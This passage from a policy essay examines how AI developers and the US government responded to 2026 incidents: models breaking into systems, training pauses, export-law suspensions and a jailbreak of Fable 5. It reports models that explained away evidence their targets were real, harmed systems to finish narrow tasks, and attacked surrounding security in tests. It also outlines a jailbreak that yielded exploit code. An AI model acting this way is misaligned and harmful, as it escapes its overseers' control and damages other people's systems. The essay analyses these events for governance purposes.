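In its July disclosure, Anthropic praised OpenAI for publishing its report, then listed four differences between the two cases that favoured Anthropic. For example, Anthropic had discovered the incidents itself, and its newest model had stopped after identifying its target as real. Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, meaning a model's tendency to behave as its developer intends.

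That comparison did not last long. On 31 August Anthropic blamed two alignment problems as well as poor security. Claude had explained away evidence that its targets were real, and had been willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. In September Anthropic admitted that its pre-release tests had not revealed misalignment this severe. If Anthropic had hoped to win customers by looking safer than OpenAI, these admissions made that harder.

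OpenAI also used the incident to show that its next model, Astra, was better. It built a test based on the break-in, in which a model could attack the security systems around it instead of solving its assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model to date, and a few weeks later it was shelving Astra's successor. The test result is useful to customers, but it provides little evidence about other kinds of misbehaviour because OpenAI designed the test after the incident and ran it itself.

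Competition probably did more to limit the pauses than to cause them. OpenAI and Anthropic both restarted most work within weeks and kept selling their existing products. This matches the invented example once a safeguard is ready, but a company that had fixed the problem and saw no reason to wait would do the same.

### Causes that arrived together

Learning explains Anthropic's review better than the alternatives, since publicity alone would not have led the company to search its own records for hidden incidents. The causes of the other responses are harder to separate because, between July and September, the companies faced a serious incident, a stronger model, and pressure from employees and lawmakers while preparing for their share sales. OpenAI would probably have restricted Astra even without the break-in, because its safety framework already required stronger safeguards for a model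 at the Critical level.

Most of the actions in the table were also companies' responses to their own incidents or models. Anthropic's review is the only action that a company explicitly attributed to a rival's incident. One example shows that a rival can respond this way, but not how often rivals would. It also doesn't show whether Anthropic would have published its findings if OpenAI had stayed silent, or if Anthropic had not been about to ask investors for money.

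Disclosure did become more common over the season. The Straits Times reported that by 23 October, OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. OpenAI had been searching its records since July, and a harder search can find more incidents even if models are behaving better, so the figure does not show that incidents were becoming more frequent.

### Delays without an incident

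OpenAI's September pause and Anthropic's halt to cyber evaluations had both ended by the start of December, but Anthropic's two November delays were still in force. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei wrote that the training delay was not due to any incident or credible concern about one. He said the company wanted better security for its model weights and better alignment before it trained the next generation.

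If that is true, a developer can slow down without an incident forcing it to, though the summer's events may have raised the standard it sets itself. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and six weeks is about half of a three-month lead. According to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026), Anthropic fixed more than 18,000 weaknesses in its internal systems during the delay. It also postponed the full internal use of a frontier model. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) notes that smaller research projects continue and will make up for some of the lost time.

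Outsiders can do little to check the delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date and that the company alone decides when it is ready. Anthropic had already told investors in its prospectus of 26 October, before its shares began trading on 19 November, that it was delaying the training of a new model for more than a month. Though sceptical, *Same Song, New Ticker* accepts that something in the schedule did change, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. The prospectus is therefore better evidence of the delay than the essay, although it listed the delay among the risks to the business, while the essay presented it as an example of responsible conduct.

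The share price rose by about 7% on the day of the essay. Tech Trenches warns against reading much into this, because index funds had to buy the shares that day. But the rise does at least suggest that a six-week delay did not alarm investors.

Leaders at OpenAI responded by proposing limits that would apply to everyone. A few hours after Amodei's essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how far a superintelligence could exceed human intelligence, according to UA.News. On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested that developers agree on a common ceiling for their models' capabilities until they can monitor the models' behaviour better. A ceiling that everyone respected would remove the main commercial objection to a pause, that rivals would use the time to get ahead.

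Pachocki suggests perplexity as one measure. It shows how well a model predicts the next token in a text, with lower scores meaning better predictions. Exame reports that on a fixed sample of OpenAI's internal code, the logarithm of perplexity was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. If these are natural logarithms, GPT-3.5's average uncertainty was equivalent to choosing among 2.7 equally likely tokens, and GPT-4's to choosing among 2.5. Pachocki thinks new capabilities may appear between 0.68 and 0.70, equivalent to choosing between about 2 tokens, but he does not know what they would be and does not propose that range as the ceiling.

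A ceiling based on perplexity alone would be easy to get around. Laboratories test on different data, so their scores are comparable only if they agree on a shared test. Later training can also make a model much more capable without changing the perplexity measured at the first stage. Pachocki therefore wants several measures and common testing standards. No developer has to follow his proposal.

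## When governments decide who gets access

Governments can impose limits that AI companies can only propose to one another. In June 2026, a US directive led Anthropic to take two new models offline for almost three weeks, and officials persuaded OpenAI to limit the launch of another new model to about 20 customers. Anthropic had helped prompt this government involvement by warning the US government about Mythos.

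### From a warning to an executive order

David Sacks, who co-leads President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, blamed Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for the government's involvement. The Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* quotes Sacks as saying that Amodei came to Washington in April and "basically said that he had created a cyber weapon called Mythos". Sacks accepted that the warning had some truth.

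The government was already testing unreleased models through the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). OpenAI and Anthropic signed testing agreements with CAISI in 2024, and Google, Microsoft and xAI did so in May 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments by then, but developers did not have to act on them. The day before the May agreements, the press reported that the White House was considering a mandatory review because of Mythos.

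The order that Trump signed on 2 June set up a voluntary review instead. Under Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified tests of cyber capabilities to decide which systems count as "covered frontier models". A developer can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and can work with officials to choose those partners. Agencies had 60 days to work out the details. Under section 3(c), nothing in this part of the order authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance.

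The 30 days end when trusted partners get the model, not at public release, as some press reports said. The law firm Fenwick points out in *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* that the public usually has to wait until after the partner phase, so the total delay can be longer.

The review can also delay defenders. In Commey's baseline, a defender with a four-month head start has about a 50% chance of finishing its work before attackers get a substitute. If the government's review takes the first 30 days and the public release date stays the same, that chance falls to about 39%, because the defender has less time and attackers may get a substitute during the review.

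### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected Glasswing partners on 9 June. Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring it to get a licence before any foreign national, including its own employees, could use either model inside or outside the United States. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but gave no reason for the restriction, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026).

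The directive was aimed at foreigners, but Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it took both models offline for everyone, including American customers.

Lutnick relied on export law, not the executive order signed ten days earlier. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) identifies two legal grounds in his letter. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations lets the department's Bureau of Industry and Security tell a company that it needs a licence for particular exports.

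It is doubtful whether using a hosted model counts as an export, because the user never receives the weights. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, each answer does reach the user, but Lutnick placed the licence requirement on the models themselves. The bureau has also said that potential access alone is not a "release" of technology. Members of the House of Representatives questioned this new use of export law on 18 June, in a letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026). The bureau's head, Jeffrey Kessler, later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026).

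The directive followed a report by researchers at Amazon, Anthropic's main cloud provider, who had found a jailbreak, or a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The jailbreak got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. InfoQ (2026) reports that Amazon's security team took the finding to the White House. It also quotes Sacks as hoping Anthropic would fix the problem and Fable would return to general release as soon as possible.

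Mythos 5 came back first, although it had fewer safeguards. On 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of approved organisations to use it without a licence, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He had concluded that there were adequate safeguards against these organisations passing the model's capabilities to others. Fable 5 was for the general public, so its return depended more on what it would refuse to do. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 was back on sale the next day.

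Anthropic made concessions to get its models back online. It says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that a new filter blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks harmless programming requests more often. The company promised the government earlier access to its most advanced models, prompt reports of serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. Bove (2026) calls the result a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

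### The restricted launch of GPT-5.6 Sol

On the day Mythos 5 partly returned, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models, the strongest of which is Sol, to a small group of customers. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says that the government had requested the limit and that OpenAI had shared the participants' names with it. The Associated Press reported that the administration had approved the roughly 20 customers. OpenAI's account is consistent with the company having chosen the customers itself and only informed officials. But even if officials had no formal veto, OpenAI might not have ignored their objections, because it had just seen a rival lose two products.

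The government wanted to keep Sol's cyber capabilities from criminals and hostile states, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI said Sol was better at finding and fixing flaws than at carrying out whole attacks, and that it did not reach the "Critical" level in the company's safety framework. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found bugs and some components of an attack but did not build a complete working exploit on its own. OpenAI conceded that such tests can't cover every way people might use a model.

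OpenAI objected to making this kind of government process permanent because it would keep the best tools from customers, security teams and foreign partners. It accepted the restriction as the fastest route to a general release while the government designed a repeatable procedure. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that CAISI ran further tests and that OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. The government then cleared the model, and OpenAI set the public release for 9 July (Holmberg, *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*, 2026).

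| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 June | Trump orders a voluntary review of advanced models |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 12 June | Lutnick requires a licence for foreign nationals' use; Anthropic takes both models offline |
| 26 June | Selected US organisations regain Mythos 5; OpenAI opens GPT-5.6 to about 20 customers |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls on Anthropic's models |
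| 1 July | Fable 5 returns to the public |
| 9 July | OpenAI's date for the public release of GPT-5.6 |
| 16 July | Moonshot opens hosted access to Kimi K3 |
| 27 July | Moonshot publishes Kimi K3's weights |

### Whether the danger was distinctive

Anthropic argued that Amazon had found nothing special. According to Anthropic's own tests, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same flaws. Every model it tested could also write the demonstration exploit, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's weaker models. In Kapoor and colleagues' terms, the marginal risk from this jailbreak was close to zero.

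Anthropic stood to benefit from that conclusion, but some outside experts agreed. Alex Stamos, a security specialist at Stanford University and former head of security at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research. According to the Los Angeles Times, he found only risks that other public models, including Chinese ones, also pose. He said that almost nobody in the cybersecurity industry believed the government's action had a factual basis.

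The government could reply that the weakness in the safeguards mattered regardless of which flaws Amazon found. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, so a jailbreak that completely removed Fable's safeguards would have given the public something close to Mythos. When officials first saw Amazon's report, they may not have known how fully the technique could remove those safeguards.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) distinguished between a narrow jailbreak, which unlocks one kind of behaviour, and a universal one, which unlocks many. Testers, including the US government and AISI, had spent thousands of hours on Fable 5 without finding a universal jailbreak. Anthropic expected somebody would eventually find one, but argued that if regulators recalled every model with a narrow jailbreak, no developer could release a new model.

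Anthropic has since begun drafting a severity scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale would measure how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it requires, and how easily people can find it. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would score low on the first two. An agreed scale would help officials tell a minor fault from an emergency, but the companies drafting this one will also have their own products judged by it.

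Technical evidence may not have decided the matter. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that CAISI, which had the relevant expertise, played only a minor part in the decisions on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. It attributes the action against Anthropic to a struggle for influence among presidential advisers and business leaders. Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers later agreed that Fable's safeguards were extraordinarily strong. The public cannot read CAISI's assessment because in June the administration stopped the agency from publishing such reports.

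### Competitors and foreign customers

Anthropic lost 19 days of Fable 5 sales, and OpenAI waited 13 days for its general launch. If leading American developers are about three months apart, 19 days is about a fifth of that gap. During those 19 days, OpenAI could sell GPT-5.5 to customers who had wanted Fable. Anthropic's other models stayed on sale, which must have limited its losses.

Anthropic got a legal order after its launch, while OpenAI got a request before releasing its product. Favouritism could explain the difference, since Trump had already told federal agencies to stop using Claude and the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a security risk. But officials also had less need for an order when OpenAI's product was still unreleased, and OpenAI had just seen what could happen if it refused.

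When companies negotiate separately with officials, good relations become a commercial asset. RUSI notes that a company may benefit if the government names it a trusted partner. The roughly 20 firms with early access to Sol had an advantage over their competitors, as did the members of Project Glasswing. The Fable case also gives developers a reason to look for jailbreaks in rivals' models and report them to officials, who may suspend a product before anyone knows how serious the problem is.

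Foreign customers learned that they could lose an American model overnight. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) reported concern among developers and their customers. Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* warned that the government could suspend American companies' main products with little notice and under criteria it has not made public. Risk analysts at RANE (2026) expected such limits to help Chinese developers sell competing models abroad.

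Besides turning to open weights, countries may try to build their own models. RUSI points to a British industry group planning a "fully sovereign" model, and to Latam-GPT in Latin America. Latam-GPT is poor evidence that the directive had this effect, because Chile's president announced it in February, four months before the directive. The British plan came out around the same time as the directive, but the large companies behind it had probably begun discussing it earlier.

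RANE published its analysis on 29 June, the day before the controls ended, so it was a forecast of lost customers, not a count. Measuring the loss would be difficult because Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, which leaves almost no earlier use for comparison. Customers could also switch to an older Claude model without leaving Anthropic, and the July launches of GPT-5.6 and Kimi K3 would have changed the market anyway. The best evidence would be usage data by country, comparing foreign customers who lost Fable with similar customers who had never used it.

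### Kimi K3 and the limits of acting alone

Lutnick could stop Anthropic from serving foreigners, but he could not recall the weights of Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot published 45 days after his letter. If the American controls had lasted through July, a foreign company with enough hardware could have downloaded K3 instead of waiting for a licence, and smaller companies could have rented it.

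However, K3 was much weaker than the restricted models at offensive cyber tasks, so controls on Mythos 5 could still have kept some capability from attackers who had only K3. But if Anthropic's tests are right, the controls did not keep the abilities described in Amazon's report from anyone, because Kimi K2.7 already had them.

A government acting alone can therefore succeed for a limited time, as long as it targets capabilities that foreign models lack. K3's release does not show that the controls encouraged foreign developers to release more models, because Moonshot would have been training such a large model well before June, and the controls had ended by the time K3 launched.

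### Whether developers will keep warning

A developer that discovers a dangerous capability can warn officials or keep quiet. Let B be what a warning is worth to the developer, through a better reputation and less harm that it would have to pay for. Let D be the cost of a government delay. The chance of a delay is p if the developer warns officials and q if it keeps quiet. The warning pays if

B > (p − q) × D.

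Suppose, with invented numbers, that a warning is worth $20 million and that a three-week delay costs $45 million.

| Government's behaviour | Chance of delay after a warning (p) | Chance of delay after silence (q) | Expected cost of warning | Net gain from warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rarely intervenes | 10% | 5% | $2.25 million | $17.75 million |
| Intervenes mainly after warnings | 70% | 10% | $27 million | −$7 million |
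| Tests every advanced model | 70% | 70% | $0 | $20 million |

In the last two rows, a warning is equally likely to lead to a delay, but the developer keeps quiet only in the first of the two. Intervention discourages warnings when developers can avoid it by staying silent. If officials test every advanced model anyway, a developer loses nothing by warning them first. Penalties for hiding a danger would have a similar effect, because they give developers a reason not to stay silent.

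Sacks's remarks suggest that at least some officials connect developers' warnings with government intervention. A developer that heard Sacks blame Amodei for alarming Washington might decide to say less next time. But the government asked OpenAI to restrict Sol's launch even though OpenAI said the model was below its highest danger level. Playing down a model's danger may therefore not protect a developer, although OpenAI had shown officials what Sol could do before the launch.

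Developers continued to issue warnings after June. OpenAI warned about Astra in August, and both it and Anthropic disclosed break-ins by their own models. These examples are evidence that developers did not generally go silent, but nobody outside the companies knows which warnings they decided not to give. OpenAI was also planning to limit Astra's cyber functions itself, so a government restriction would have harmed it less than a restriction on a product it wanted to sell to everyone.

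A developer risks much less by warning about a rival's model than by warning about its own. Anthropic's September warning about the Chinese model GLM-5.3, for example, put none of its own sales at risk. Officials should therefore be more suspicious of warnings about rivals' models than of a company's warnings about its own.

### An unpublished review process

The administration finished its voluntary framework in August but did not publish it, CBS News reported on 10 September in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). It was still unpublished on 13 October, according to *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Conner, 2026). It was unclear which models the framework covered, who could read it, and whether it barred developers from sharing models with foreign governments. A ban on sharing could keep AISI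 from testing American models before their release.

Stan (2026) writes in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the large companies have read the rules, but most open-source developers have not. A company that knows the threshold can plan its tests and launch dates around it, while a smaller competitor has to guess.

Critics doubt that the review is voluntary. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called it an involuntary licensing system in practice, and the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reached the same conclusion. But according to an analysis in Just Security, courts would quickly block a compulsory permit scheme that no statute authorizes. A company may still comply, because it could lose weeks of sales even if it won in court.

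The review also has gaps if it really is voluntary. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the review would miss dangerous models if their developers declined to take part, officials defined the covered models too narrowly, or 30 days were too short to find the risks.

In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) accepts that governments may reasonably review powerful models before release, but wants them to publish the thresholds that trigger a review. Export rules have long included unclassified limits for encryption and computer hardware, while the government has kept its assessment methods secret. With a published capability threshold, developers would also know when to expect a review, and could not avoid one merely by describing their models less alarmingly.

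Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all released flagship models in November, so the review did not prevent major launches. The launch dates alone do not show whether officials examined these models before release, or whether the review delayed any of them.

The European Union has comparable powers, but sets them out in a published law. RUSI explains that Articles 91 and 92 of the EU's AI Act allow officials to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models and evaluate the models. Under Article 93, the European Commission can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and it can fine a developer that refuses. A developer can therefore read in advance what officials may do after it reports a danger. Even so, RUSI reports that AI companies are reluctant to give the EU's AI Office access to their models because it is a regulator.
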